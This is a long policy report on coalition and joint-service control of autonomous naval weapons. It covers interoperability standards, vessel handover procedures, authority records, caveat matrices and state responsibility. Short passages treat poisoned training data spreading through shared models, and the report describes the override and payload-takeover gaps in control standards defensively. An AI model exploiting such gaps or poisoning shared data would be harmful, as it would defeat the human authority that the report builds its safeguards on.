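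There is a sound argument for weighing the risk of delay against the benefits of further testing. As an invented example, suppose a ship has a 2% chance each month of suffering a damaging drone attack, and a new system would stop half of those attacks. Three more months of testing would add about 3 percentage points to the chance of damage. The delay is worthwhile if the tests have, say, a 10% chance of preventing an equally serious accident, but not if the chance is 1%. A review process that never estimates the risk of waiting will sometimes make the wrong choice. Making an official responsible for each hurdle, with a deadline, also seems sensible whatever one thinks about autonomous weapons.

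Slower review is most justified when earlier test results don't apply to the new setting. Another unit's test may cover the same launcher but different supervisors, traffic and weather, all of which affect the team's performance. A retrained classifier should always count as a material change, even if the hardware is identical. Coalitions face further difficulties in accepting an ally's results.

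The memo's reporting duties also give officials a reason to approve. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force that coordinates counter-drone work. The published descriptions mention no matching report for an approval that turns out badly. A navy that borrows the memo's deadlines could correct this imbalance by requiring a signed reason for every approval and denial and reviewing a sample of each a year later.

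Interim approval suits the frigate's missile defence better than Nation B's attacks on boats. The frigate could use its automatic mode in open water for 60 days, against uncrewed targets only, while trials for the strait continue. If nobody renews the approval, the mode switches off. Authority for Nation B's vessels to fire at crewed boats should wait for the full trial, because a mistake could kill a fishing crew, while delay would leave the convoy somewhat less protected.

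## Setting common technical standards across the services

Officials approve a weapon together with the consoles and crews that took part in its tests. But control of a vessel may have to pass to another crew during a mission, for instance when the frigate sails out of radio range and only a patrol aircraft can still reach the vessel. In the invented task group, suppose Nation B's navy supervises its vessels from consoles aboard the frigate, and Nation B's air force flies the aircraft. One national policy covers both crews, so national law does not prevent the transfer. But the two services have bought different equipment from different suppliers, and the transfer will fail unless they have agreed on common technical standards.

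### What has to match

| Layer | What the services must share | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Radio link | Frequencies, signal type and encryption keys | The aircraft can't receive the vessel's data |
| Message format | The order and length of the fields | The aircraft receives data that its software can't read |
| Meaning | Units, reference points and definitions | One service uses "hostile" for an officer's judgement, the other for a software label |
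| Command interface | The orders a vehicle accepts and the replies it gives | The console shows the vessel but has no command to stop it |
| Authority to command | A record of who may give which orders, within what limits | The vessel obeys someone who had no right to give the order |

Suppose the commodore lends a vessel to the aircraft for reconnaissance only, and the aircraft's operator then orders the vessel to engage track 27. The radio message arrives intact, the vessel's software reads every field, both crews use "track 27" for the same boat, and "engage" is a valid command. If the software checks only that the order came from a recognised console, the vessel fires. Engineers would count the exchange as technically perfect, although nobody had authorised the attack.

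Conversely, if the commodore gives the aircraft authority to fire but nobody changes the vessel's settings, the vessel rejects a lawful order while a tanker is under attack.

Published standards cover authority much less thoroughly than they cover radios, formats and commands, which engineers can test in a laboratory. Authority depends on what commanders have agreed.

### STANAG 4586 and its five levels

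The best-known NATO standard for sharing uncrewed vehicles is STANAG 4586, which covers aircraft. A commercial catalogue lists the 546-page interface document behind it, NATO's *Standard Interfaces of Unmanned Aircraft (UA) Control System (UCS)* (2017), as the current text. The details below come from a draft of the previous edition (NATO, 2012), so a drafter would need to check them against the 2017 text before using them in a contract.

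The standard places a common interface between the control station and the aircraft. A translator, which the draft calls a vehicle-specific module, converts the common messages into the format the aircraft uses internally. It can sit on the ground, in the aircraft or partly in both. The common interface saves a lot of work by reducing the number of adaptors a force needs. For example, a hypothetical force with five types of control station and eight types of aircraft would need 40 adaptors to connect every pair separately, but only 13 with a common interface, one for each type of station and aircraft.

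NATO defines five levels of interoperability. The examples use Nation C's drones.

| Level | What the other party can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receive sensor data indirectly | The frigate gets the drone's video through Nation C's control station |
| 2 | Receive sensor data directly | The frigate gets the video straight from the drone |
| 3 | Control and monitor the payload | The frigate's operator points the camera |
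| 4 | Control and monitor the aircraft, except for launch and recovery | The operator also steers the drone |
| 5 | Control and monitor launch and recovery | The operator lands the drone on the frigate's deck |

The levels are independent, so one station can steer a drone at level 4 while another points its camera at level 3. A station may also have permission to monitor a function without controlling it.

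Policy staff can misread the level numbers in two ways. The numbers describe who holds the controls, not how much human oversight a function needs, so a station with level 4 control might run the aircraft under human approval, a human veto or limits set in advance. The draft also counts weapons as payload, along with cameras and leaflets, so "level 3 access" can mean pointing a camera or releasing a missile. The messages let a station request each payload separately, and an agreement between services should likewise name the camera, the gun or both.

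According to the draft, compliance alone "enables, but does not achieve" full interoperability. The draft sets no standard for operators' skill and leaves each nation to decide how it will use the systems. Two compliant systems can still be unable to do much together, because countries may implement only part of the standard or register reservations. Suppliers may also define private messages for functions that the common set lacks.

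Common units remove one source of confusion. The draft specifies metric units, a single global reference for position, and a clock that counts milliseconds from the start of 2000. The clock's field is five bytes long, so it fills up in late 2034 and restarts at zero. A vessel that Nation B buys now could still be in service then. If the vessel uses such a clock to calculate an approval's age, engineers need to test what happens to an approval that a supervisor gives one second before the restart.

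### Standards for vessels, autonomy software and sensors

STANAG 4586 doesn't cover boats or submarines. *Interoperability of Armed Forces Unmanned Systems* noted that NATO had no standard spanning land, sea and air, and that STANAG 4817, intended for control stations across domains, was unfinished and not public. In October 2025, Janes' *STANAG 4817 completes NATO's MUS jigsaw* described the standard as in the last stages of development before possible ratification. Before making STANAG 4817 a condition of any contract, a staff should check whether NATO has since ratified it and which allies have implemented it.

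The standard began as a design for high-level command and control of uncrewed maritime systems. Its developers later added lower-level messages that vehicles use to report their state and receive tasks. In June 2025, NATO's Task Force X Baltic used the draft standard to pass positions and contacts from uncrewed vessels into Mainsail, a NATO program that looks for unusual behaviour near undersea cables and pipelines. This was a useful trial at sea of the messages' format and meaning. Janes does not describe a test of transferring control of an armed vessel, which is much harder than reporting a contact.

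The US Navy's Unmanned Maritime Autonomy Architecture (UMAA) instead standardises the interfaces between software components inside a vessel or underwater vehicle. The Navy's *PEO USC Science and Technology Directorate Portfolio and UMAA Overview* (2024) lists UMAA's aims as reusing software across programmes and letting companies supply single components instead of whole systems, with the government owning the interface definitions. According to a brief by the software supplier RTI, UMAA divides a vehicle's work into seven core functions, whose programs exchange messages over a common data bus. The Navy has published version 3.0.1 of the interface documents, though a later version may exist.

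UMAA makes it easier to replace a vessel's navigation program, but compliance does not ensure that any compliant console can control the vessel or that an aircraft can take command of it. Slides from the U.S. Navy (2020) list common control of vehicles as a separate project alongside UMAA, so a contract needs a requirement for each.

The US Air Force's counterpart is the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), which separates the software that flies the mission from the aircraft that carries it. In February 2026, the US Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* reported that RTX Collins' software was flying on General Atomics' YFQ-42 and Shield AI's on Anduril's YFQ-44. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* describes the YFQ-44 switching from Shield AI's software to Anduril's own in mid-flight.

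These flights are good evidence that software can move between aircraft, but weaker evidence that A-GRA is a joint standard. Open Arsenal calls it the department's leading framework of its kind but describes its use only in the Air Force. Mobility Engineering's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* attributes it to a consortium. Even if the Navy and Marine Corps helped write it, they would still have to include it in their own contracts before it helped joint operations.

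The U.S. Air Force also publishes the *Universal Command and Control (C2) Interface (UCI) Standard* (2026), a message standard meant to work on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. It reached version 2.5 in January. The standard deliberately leaves the encoding and transport open, and each programme may adopt only the messages it needs. Two compliant programmes might therefore have few messages in common, or might encode the same message differently and need a translator. An order that required only "UCI compliance" would not solve either problem.

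SAPIENT, a standard from Britain's Dstl, covers sensors. Each sensor analyses its own data and sends a short report of what it detected, where, and with what confidence, which takes much less bandwidth than raw video. A central program combines the reports and can send tasks back, such as pointing a camera at something a radar found. The British Standards Institution publishes the interface as BSI Flex 335, whose second version appeared in 2024, and Britain's defence ministry has adopted it for counter-drone systems. It would suit Nation C's drones and the frigate's radar well, but it would not by itself let anyone take over an armed vessel.

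### Handing over a vessel

No finished and published standard appears to cover the transfer of an armed vessel from a frigate to an aircraft. Nation B could borrow the control messages of STANAG 4586, which are public and fairly complete. The procedure might run as follows:

1. The frigate's supervisor refuses any open request to fire, cancels live approvals and makes the gun safe.
2. The aircraft's console broadcasts a request to find vehicles it can use. The vessel's software replies with the functions on offer and identifies the vessel, its owner and its mission.
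3. The aircraft requests permission to monitor only. Its supervisor checks by voice that both crews see the same position, course and camera picture.
4. The frigate's supervisor reads out the vessel's mode, limits and remaining ammunition, and the aircraft's supervisor repeats them.
5. The frigate's console gives up control, and the aircraft's console requests it separately for the steering, the camera and the gun.
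6. The vessel's software grants or refuses each request, and the radio link moves to the aircraft.
7. The aircraft's supervisor orders a small change of course, tests the stop command and accepts the vessel by voice. The gun stays safe until the responsible commander releases it.

Step 5 conflicts with the task group's rule for a change of watch, under which the outgoing supervisor keeps control until the incoming one accepts it. In the draft standard, a vehicle must refuse a second station's request for control while the first station has it, unless the second station sends an "override". Either the frigate must therefore release control first, briefly leaving the vessel without a supervisor, or the aircraft must override the frigate. The draft includes messages to coordinate the radio switch and report on the handover, which may close the gap if suppliers implement them well.

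The override is useful if, for example, a missile hits the frigate and the aircraft has to take control of the vessel without a reply from the frigate's console. But the vessel's software only detects that a recognised station has sent an override, not whether the person at that station outranks the one they are displacing. Nation B should restrict the command to named posts and make every override put the gun on safe.

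Another rule in the draft lets the station that controls the vehicle take over a payload from another station. If the navy lends the aircraft control of the steering but keeps control of the gun, the aircraft can take over the gun as well. The software would not enforce the commodore's "reconnaissance only" order. Nation B needs an extra lock on the gun that the station controlling the steering can't override.

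The draft allows up to a second for each handover message but doesn't guarantee delivery within that time. Under the task group's lost-link rule, a vessel that has been out of contact for ten seconds can't start an engagement until the new link has held for 60 seconds. If the radio switch takes 12 seconds (an invented figure), the vessel can't start an engagement for at least 72 seconds, in which time a boat approaching at 15 m/s covers more than a kilometre. Crews should therefore hand over each vessel before it reaches the dangerous part of the strait.

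### What the messages leave out

The table compares what the aircraft's supervisor needs with the draft's messages for requesting control, granting it and identifying the vehicle.

| Information | Does the draft carry it? |
|---|---|
| Vehicle, type and owning country | Yes |
| Function on offer, and whether to monitor or control it | Yes |
| Request, release or override | Yes |
| Mission | Yes, as a short identifier |
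| Remaining limits on area, time and shots | Partly: separate messages can attach conditions to a task, such as "before waypoint 9" |
| Software release | No, only the manufacturer's design block |
| Current oversight level for each function | No |
| Confidence in a target's classification | No |
| Open requests and live approvals | No |
| Responsible commander | No: the messages identify stations, not people |

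Other messages, private messages or the 2017 edition may fill some of these gaps. The conditions on a task need particular care because a control station sends them to the vehicle, and a new station may not receive those the old one set. The aircraft could take over a vessel without its supervisor knowing that the vessel still had orders to turn north at a waypoint.

A short authority record that travels with the vessel would cover most of the rest. An invented record for vessel 3 might list engagement by approval only, the commodore as responsible commander, box 4 as the permitted area, an expiry time of 14:30, four shots left, no current approvals and software release 5.2. The commander's staff would sign the record electronically so that nobody else could alter it. The vessel would check each order against the record and hold fire if the record was missing or out of date. It would then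 reject the earlier order to engage track 27, because the record would give the aircraft no right to fire.

The services also have to agree on what new fields mean. "Approval" has to require the same thing of both crews, or the field will only give them false assurance. Confidence scores are a bigger problem. Suppose that when the navy's classifier gives a score of 0.9, it is right nine times in ten, while the air force's is right seven times in ten. Both scores fit the same field, but a supervisor who moved between the systems would trust the air force's classifier too much. The standard should require a link to the test data behind each score.

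### Government architecture or supplier's platform

A navy that wants common control has two main options. It can own the interface and require suppliers to build to it, or it can buy one company's platform and connect everything to that. Both reduce the 40 adaptors in the earlier example to 13, so the main difference is who may change the interface and who may refuse to connect a competitor.

Complying with an open standard can add proportionally more to the price of a cheap vessel than an expensive one. *Autonomous surface vehicle*, by the US research organisation MITRE, calls the Unmanned Maritime Autonomy Architecture (UMAA) "both a solution and a challenge" for small uncrewed vessels. If the equipment needed for compliance cost $30,000 per vessel (an invented figure), it would add 1.5% to the price of a $2 million vessel but 30% to the price of a $100,000 boat that the navy expects to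 lose. MITRE's *A Low-Cost Solution for the U.S. Navy's Unmanned Maritime Autonomy Architecture Compliance* offers a cheaper combination of hardware and software for small vehicles. This suggests that the burden is real, although MITRE is also promoting its own solution.

A supplier's platform is often quicker to field because one company can make every design decision, whereas NATO took more than four years to get from one edition of STANAG 4586 to the next. Once a common interface exists, however, it may be the faster option. Open Arsenal claims that A-GRA lets the Air Force move autonomy software between aircraft in hours, not months. The claim comes from the standard's promoters and presumably covers only installation, because a new program still needs testing and its supervisors still need to learn its faults. The mid-air switch would break the task group's rules unless the supervisor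 had already qualified on both programs.

Lock-in is the strongest argument for government ownership of the interface. A company that owns the only interface can raise its price, and a navy whose vessels all depend on it has no alternative. The White House complains in NSPM-11 of "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and orders agencies to speed up the purchase of AI models from several suppliers. An open interface doesn't remove the dependence entirely. A supplier can put the most useful functions into proprietary messages, or keep the data that a rival would need to train a replacement. The contract should therefore give the navy rights to those messages and that data, and the navy should occasionally replace a component in an exercise to check that it still can.

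Neither open standards nor proprietary platforms are clearly more secure. An enemy can read a public standard such as UCI, and a flaw in a shared interface could affect every vehicle that uses it. A proprietary platform hides its details better, but a single break-in at the supplier might expose the whole fleet, and fewer outsiders can look for mistakes. Both should rely on encryption keys to protect messages, because a secret format won't stay secret.

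On balance, a navy should own the interface between vehicles and control stations, including the authority record, because services and allies have to connect through it. Suppliers can compete over what lies behind it. A supplier's platform makes sense as a temporary measure for an urgent need, provided the contract sets a date and a price for moving to the common interface.

### How much to make compulsory

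An organisation can own a standard without requiring everyone to use it. A reference design is a worked example that programmes may adapt, while a mandatory standard binds them. A mandate gives an aircraft's crew some confidence that a vessel will respond, but it can also lock in a poor design and exclude small companies. A reference design avoids those problems, but if each programme adapts it differently, the services end up with related systems that can't communicate with each other.

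Common interfaces become more necessary when commands use different systems. MeriTalk reports that the leaders of Project Agincourt, the Pentagon's effort to speed the adoption of uncrewed systems, called in a letter of 19 October 2026 for each regional command to "build its own mix" of systems instead of adopting a uniform set. If the Pacific and European commands choose different vessels, a unit that moves between them can work with local equipment only if the interfaces are the same.

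The best compromise is a small compulsory core:

- identity, time and position;
- requests for control, release and override;
- the stop command and its acknowledgement;
- the authority record;
- one agreed encoding, and at least one radio link that every unit carries.

Everything else, from route planning to the design of the autonomy software, could follow a reference design. The core should apply to any vehicle that another service may have to control. A cheap boat that only its own unit will use could get a waiver with an expiry date.

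The services should test compliance by connecting products from different companies, because two teams can interpret the same paragraph of a standard differently. Project Agincourt's leaders say that competitions and exercises will determine which systems the Pentagon buys in quantity. The leaders could include a handover between services in those trials and refuse to expand any shared system that another service's crew can't take over.

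### Who can impose a joint standard in the United States

Authority over interoperability is confusing even within one service. RAND's *Authority to Issue Interoperability Policy* (2014) traced American laws and Navy instructions, as they stood in July 2011, to identify who could set this policy for one branch of Navy engineering. It found 13 separate paths of authority leading to four parties: the Secretary of the Navy, the department's chief information officer, its assistant secretary for acquisition, and that official's chief systems engineer. The rules have probably changed since, but a staff can still use the report's method of listing each claim to authority with its legal source and conditions.

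The services have the most practical power over standards because they hold most of the money and sign most of the contracts. Each can require a standard for its own equipment, as the Navy has with UMAA and the Air Force with A-GRA, but none can impose one on another service. The Joint Staff, which supports the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, can describe what the forces need in common and write it into joint doctrine. It doesn't run the services' purchasing programmes, so its requirements take effect only when the services pay for them.

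A newer candidate for setting joint standards is the Pentagon's portfolio manager for unmanned systems, which leads Project Agincourt. Hegseth created the project on 30 September 2026. According to the National Law Review, the office will recommend how to divide investment among the forces, coordinate requirements with the services, test a new way of buying equipment and report to senior leaders. Its coordinating role makes it well placed to draft a joint standard, but most funding and purchasing will stay with the services, so it would need the secretary's backing to enforce one. The simplest way to enforce it would be to recommend that a programme lose funding until it complies.

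The project's main task is to set up the planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which a four-star officer would lead. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November that sets the next steps:

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the forces and direct the services on careers in robotics |
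| 31 December 2026 | Confer with Congress on the command's powers to buy equipment and act somewhat like a service |
| 7 January 2027 | Nominate a commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operational capability |

Sources disagree on whether the Pentagon can do this without Congress. Vincent reports that a new command of this kind needs authorisation by statute. The National Law Review argues that the president can create one under existing law, with notice to Congress, but that the Senate must confirm its commander and that its special budget and buying powers may need legislation. On either account, the command may need Congress to grant those powers. They matter most for standards, because without them the command could ask for common interfaces but not pay for them. Under the memo, the secretary can delegate the powers he already has if Congress doesn't act.

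The Senate's draft defence bill would give a similar command its own budget line and authority over operational testing. Testing authority might be the more effective of the two, since the command could refuse to pass a vessel that failed a joint handover. Only the Senate's version includes this provision.

New organisations could also make the problem worse. Hegseth has said that each service will set up its own component of the joint command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Army has already ordered a new command for autonomous systems and a single executive to buy them. If each of these bodies chooses its own architecture before the joint command exists, the command will inherit several.

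Until the command has legal powers and money, the secretary of defense is best able to bind all the services at once. A short directive could specify the compulsory core standards, the date after which new contracts must include them, and the official who grants waivers. Waiting until October 2027 would be a mistake, because vessels the services order before then may still be in use decades later.

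### Sharing data and models

Services may also want to share AI models and the data behind them. In NSPM-11, the White House ordered the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to start joint exchanges of AI data and models within 120 days, by 3 October 2026. The exchanges must serve common missions and be accessible from several enclaves, which are networks that agencies keep separate for security. There appears to be no public report that the exchanges have begun, though agencies could have started them in secret.

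Such an exchange could save a lot of duplicated work. If the Air Force has labelled a million pictures of small boats, the Navy can start with those. But pictures from an aircraft show decks from above, while pictures from a vessel show hulls from the side through spray, so a classifier that is 95% accurate in one setting may do far worse in the other. The services may also use different labels. If one service's "fast boat" covers both racing boats and armed patrol craft, combining its pictures with another service's narrower "attack craft" would teach the model to confuse racing boats with armed ones.

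Each entry in the exchange should record where the data came from, how the labellers defined each category, the conditions in which testers measured performance, and the known failures. The receiving service should treat an imported model as new, retest it with its own supervisors, and keep a list of every system that uses it. Otherwise, a poisoned dataset or hidden fault could spread from one service to all of them, and nobody would know which vessels to stop.

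## Agreeing the rules within a coalition

Nation B's defence ministry can order its navy and air force to follow the same rule, but nobody can give that order to Nations A, B and C together. Each government lends its units to the commodore for agreed tasks and keeps the right to refuse a particular use of them. The three nations could share radios, message formats and an authority record and still disagree about whether a vessel may fire.

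### What a working link leaves open

Allies have different treaties and oversight policies, so when the commander in The Cove's example receives a target recommendation from an ally's model, he or she has to ask whether the ally's standard or Australia's applies. The article argues that Australian commanders in practice use whichever standard the partner has built into the targeting tool, although they answer to Australian law. A supervisor from Nation B at one of the frigate's consoles would be in the same position. Governments' public commitments also differ. In September 2025, 42 states, not including Australia, jointly called for "meaningful human control" at the UN talks on autonomous weapons.

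AI also makes secrecy between allies harder to manage. Lin-Greenberg (2020), in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, explains that allies have usually shared finished intelligence, such as a briefing that leaves out how the country got the information. AI systems may need far more raw images and signals, which can reveal what a country's sensors can and can't detect. Allies also worry about how partners will use the data. The United States hesitated to share intelligence with South Vietnam because it feared communist sympathisers would pass it on. Turkey may have used intelligence meant for the fight against Islamic State to target Kurdish forces.

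The Strategist's *Ukraine shows AI changing how coalitions fight* describes NATO's problem as a grid of five operational domains, three levels of command and five levels of classification, which makes 75 combinations without counting the number of nations. The article quotes a view that effective real-time decisions across them are impossible without AI. But combining information can make it harder to share. If a summary draws on nine open reports and one secret report, security officers will normally classify the whole summary as secret. Nation C could then lose access to a summary that includes information from its own drones.

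Public trust in AI also varies between countries. In a 2018 survey that Lin-Greenberg cites, 43% of Turks, 25% of Americans, 21% of Canadians and 13% of Japanese said they trusted AI. The survey covered the public rather than officers and predates modern chatbots, but public opinion can lead ministers to restrict what their forces do. In another survey, 74% of South Koreans and 72% of Germans opposed lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 52% of Americans. Lin-Greenberg suggests that the South Korean or German government might refuse to let an ally use such weapons on its territory.

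Public opinion can shift quickly. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup poll in which 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it, but views changed if respondents thought another country was working on them. An ally's limits may therefore loosen in a crisis or tighten after an accident, and the commodore needs to hear of any change within hours.

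### Three ways to reconcile oversight rules

The simplest method is to apply the strictest rule to everyone, so that if one nation requires approval for a function, they all do. Crews learn one drill, and no government has to explain why its ships took part in something it forbids at home. But a rule that suits Nation B's vessels would leave the frigate almost defenceless against the 900 m/s missile, because nobody would have time to approve each shot.

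This method also tends towards a ban as a coalition grows. Suppose, as an invented example, that each member independently has a 10% chance of forbidding a certain function. The chance that at least one of *n* members forbids it is:

1 − 0.9ⁿ

That is 27% for three nations, 65% for ten and 97% for NATO's 32. Sometimes there is no strictest rule to adopt. For example, Nation A might require two officers to approve a shot, while Nation B requires one officer who can see live video. Requiring two officers with live video would satisfy both governments, but it would be slower than either rule alone.

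Alternatively, each nation could apply its own rules to its own systems. Governments keep full control, and crews use the procedures they trained on. This works well when the systems operate separately, as when the frigate defends itself, but fails when one nation acts on the output of another's system. Nation A's officer may check a nomination only lightly, because Nation B will decide whether to fire. Nation B's supervisor may see that the frigate has nominated a boat and assume that an officer there has identified it. Both crews would then have followed their rules without anyone identifying the boat. A commodore could also send every difficult strike to the nation with the loosest rules.

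Finally, the nations can agree on a common minimum and let each add national caveats. A caveat binds only the nation that makes it, so a cautious ally can take part without restricting the others. In Afghanistan, such caveats kept some nations' troops out of certain regions and tasks. The method fails if the commodore learns of a caveat only when a vessel rejects an order, or if negotiators set the minimum so low that it rules nothing out.

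Caveats can also leave the dangerous work to a few members. Lin-Greenberg notes that a small number of allies carried out most of NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo because the others had few precision-guided weapons. He expects a similar imbalance to cause resentment between countries that have military AI and those that don't. Caveats could cause the same resentment even between equally well-equipped allies.

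For the task group, a common minimum with caveats is the best choice, because it covers the points where one nation's system passes work to another's without taking away the frigate's missile defence. An invented minimum might be:

- If nobody answers, no system uses force against anything that may have people aboard.
- A named person approves each shot or signs the advance limits that allow it.
- A nomination from another nation counts as advice, whatever the sender's own policy calls it.
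- Each nation can stop its own systems immediately and explain afterwards.

### The caveat matrix

The commodore needs all of this on one page. In the invented matrix below, Nation A provides the commodore, and Nations B and C each keep a national representative on the frigate.

| Nation and function | Required level | Who may task | Who may approve | Who may stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: frigate's aid nominates targets | Advice | Commodore | Nobody, since a nomination authorises nothing | Frigate's captain |
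| A: frigate fires at fast missiles | Advance limits, plus a veto where there is time | Commodore | Captain, who signs the limits | Captain or air-defence officer |
| A: frigate fires at boats | Approval | Commodore | Captain | Commodore, captain or air-defence officer |
| B: vessels steer | Advance limits on route and speed | Commodore, through B's supervisor | B's supervisor | B's supervisor |
| B: vessels fire at boats | Approval; caveat: an officer from B must first confirm the identification | Commodore may request | B's supervisor, plus a second officer from B if other craft are close | Commodore, either officer or B's representative |
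| C: drones search and report | Advance limits on the area | Commodore | C's drone controller | C's drone controller |
| C: drones supply video for a strike on a crewed boat | Approval; caveat: C's representative must agree | Commodore may request | C's representative | C's representative |

The commodore can stop Nation B's vessel from firing, even though he or she can't make it fire. Coalition headquarters often include a national officer, nicknamed the "red card holder", who can refuse a task on the nation's behalf. That power is useful only if somebody holds it on every watch. If Nation C's representative is asleep, the drones can't support a strike, so Nation C needs to appoint a deputy or agree beforehand to a defined set of cases in which they can.

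Such matrices can easily become too large to use. The Cove proposes one for Australia that combines five phases of targeting, three tempos and three roles for AI, which makes 45 cells for a single country, but doesn't fill them in. A coalition staff could list only the rows where nations differ and apply the common minimum everywhere else.

A chatbot could help an officer find the right row of the matrix, but ordinary software should check whether the matrix allows each order. NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* describes a pilot in which AI that ran a whole wargame by itself produced a coherent story but made critical procedural failures. When the AI worked with people, it was better at teaching the rules than at applying them.

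### Testing the matrix on one boat

Suppose the frigate's aid nominates track 27, a small boat 6 km from a tanker, as an attack craft with a score of 0.93. Nation B's nearest vessel would strike it. The boat is approaching at 15 m/s, and the group must stop it at least 2 km from the tanker, so it takes about 267 seconds to cover the distance between. If processing and weapon flight take 20 seconds, people have about four minutes. (All these figures are invented.)

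The matrix gives this sequence:

1. The frigate's officer checks the nomination and sends Nation B the track number, the image, its age and the sensors behind the label.
2. The commodore requests a strike from Nation B.
3. Nation B's supervisor classifies the boat from the vessel's own camera before Nation A's label appears on the screen.
4. If the two classifications agree, the supervisor checks the surroundings and approves or refuses.
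5. If they disagree, or the supervisor can't tell, the vessel holds fire and the supervisor sends the commodore the reason.

The steps might take 75 seconds, which leaves nearly three minutes. Deciding what counts as confirmation is harder in this case than completing the steps in time.

Looking again at Nation A's picture would meet the wording of the caveat but add little. Suppose that one boat in twenty in the strait is hostile, and that a report of "attack craft" is ten times as likely for a hostile boat as for a harmless one. A single report raises the chance that the boat is hostile from 5% to about 34%, and a second, independent report raises it to about 84%. But if both reports come from the same Nation C drone video, the chance may still be close to 34%. The two nations then appear to agree, although both have relied on the same evidence. The frigate therefore has to name the sensors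 behind its label.

Suppose Nation A's high score comes from an intercepted radio message it can't release. Nation B's supervisor sees four men in a fibreglass boat, which could be an attack craft or a fishing boat. Under the caveat, the vessel can't fire. Nation A could send a short summary stating that a message intercepted six minutes earlier links the boat to an attack order. Nation B's government should decide before the mission whether its officers may rely on such a summary. A reasonable rule would let them use it to support, but not replace, what they can see for themselves.

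The frigate may still fire under Nation A's own rules, but its captain should first hear why Nation B refused. An answer of "can't tell" doesn't weaken Nation A's evidence, but "nets on deck" contradicts it. If the captain never receives the reason, the commodore can bypass a well-founded refusal by asking someone else.

### Responsibility for an ally's unlawful strike

The humanitarian journal Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) published a legal analysis of which state is accountable when AI selects a target and civilians die. The analysis starts from the principle that a state is responsible for its own internationally wrongful acts. If Nation B's vessel carries out an unlawful strike, Nation B is responsible, even if Nation A's software nominated the target.

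Nation A may also be responsible because it helped. Under Article 16 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state that assists another's wrongful act is responsible if it knows the circumstances of the act and the act would also be wrongful if the assisting state committed it. The commission's commentary adds that the state must give its help with a view to facilitating the act, and lawyers disagree about how much intent this requires. The articles aren't a treaty, but the International Court of Justice has treated Article 16 as customary law.

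The result depends heavily on the facts:

- If both crews took every feasible precaution and the boat turned out to be harmless, there may have been no violation, so Nation A can't have assisted one.
- If Nation B's supervisor approved the strike without looking and Nation A had no idea, Nation B is responsible and Nation A probably isn't.
- If Nation A had known for weeks that those supervisors approved everything, and kept sending nominations, its position would be much weaker.
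- If Nation A knew that its software mislabelled fishing boats at sunset and hid this from Nation B, it might be responsible for its own failure to take precautions, whatever happens to Nation B.

Under the second condition, Nation A may not be responsible for assisting Nation B if Nation B breaks a rule that exists only in a treaty Nation A never joined.

Boutin notes in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* that state responsibility has received relatively little attention and that most of the debate concerns autonomous weapons. The frigate's nominations come from AI that supports decisions, which has been studied less.

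A government's responsibility for an ally's mistakes depends partly on what it knows, so it might think it safer not to learn about them. In *Aiding and Assisting*, a paper for the think tank Chatham House, Moynihan (2016) calls for more openness about the help that states give each other and about how the assisting state understands the law. A coalition agreement can make openness less risky by requiring a nation that learns of a serious fault to pause the affected help immediately, so that it does not continue assisting once it knows.

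Lending people can shift more responsibility to the borrowing nation than lending equipment. If Nation B placed its supervisors at Nation A's disposal and under Nation A's exclusive direction, their acts could count as Nation A's under Article 6 of the same articles. The matrix avoids this by keeping the supervisors under Nation B's authority.

### The clauses an agreement needs

The figures in this outline are invented.

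| Clause | What the nations settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent terms | What happens under each national term if nobody answers | Under "approval", silence stops the shot |
| Releasable data | What each nation sends with a nomination | The image, its age and the type of sensor, but not the intercept |
| Model versions | Which versions may work together | A's 4.1 with B's 5.2 and C's 2.0 |
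| Accepted test results | Which tests a partner won't repeat | Camera tests, but not trials of another nation's crews |
| Notice of updates | How early partners hear of a change | 14 days, or 4 hours for an urgent security fix |
| Incident sharing | What partners report to each other, and how fast | Any request to fire at a protected vessel, within 6 hours |
| Investigation | Who leads, and who supplies logs | The nation whose weapon fired leads; the others deliver logs within 48 hours |
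| Withdrawal | How a nation removes a system | At once for legal or safety reasons, otherwise with 72 hours' notice |

Allies don't need to use the same words. Boardman and McNeish list adjectives such as "meaningful", "appropriate" and "sufficient" that governments and researchers combine with nouns such as "control", "judgment" and "involvement". Their paper also gives a NATO research group's working description, under which people must be able to make informed choices in time to influence what the AI system does. Each nation can check its own procedure against this description.

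**Releasable data.** Encryption may help keep shared data secret. Lin-Greenberg suggests secure multiparty computation, in which several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs. The three nations could feed secret data into a shared classifier and receive only its answer. That would be enough for a general warning about where attack craft might be, but it wouldn't satisfy Nation B's caveat, because the supervisor would get a label without evidence to check. Lin-Greenberg also warns that an enemy may poison an alliance's data through the member with the weakest security. Encryption could make such tampering harder to notice, because partners couldn't inspect each other's data.

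The agreement should also cover false orders. Lin-Greenberg describes a 2019 fraud in which criminals cloned an executive's voice and got an employee to transfer hundreds of thousands of dollars. He thinks multinational forces are particularly vulnerable to such tricks because their people may not know each other or their allies' procedures. The voice checks in the task group's handover procedure therefore need to be backed up by the electronically signed authority record. If someone who sounds like the commodore orders a strike that the record doesn't allow, the vessel should hold fire.

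**Model versions.** *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), an August white paper from the German research institute fortiss, recommends recording AI model versions in the same ledger as a system's other software components. The ledger would also track export-control status and multinational interoperability requirements. This matters because a sound update can still be unusable in a coalition. If version 4.2 of Nation A's classifier contains a component that Nation A may not export to Nation B, any Nation B vessel using the classifier has to stay on version 4.1.

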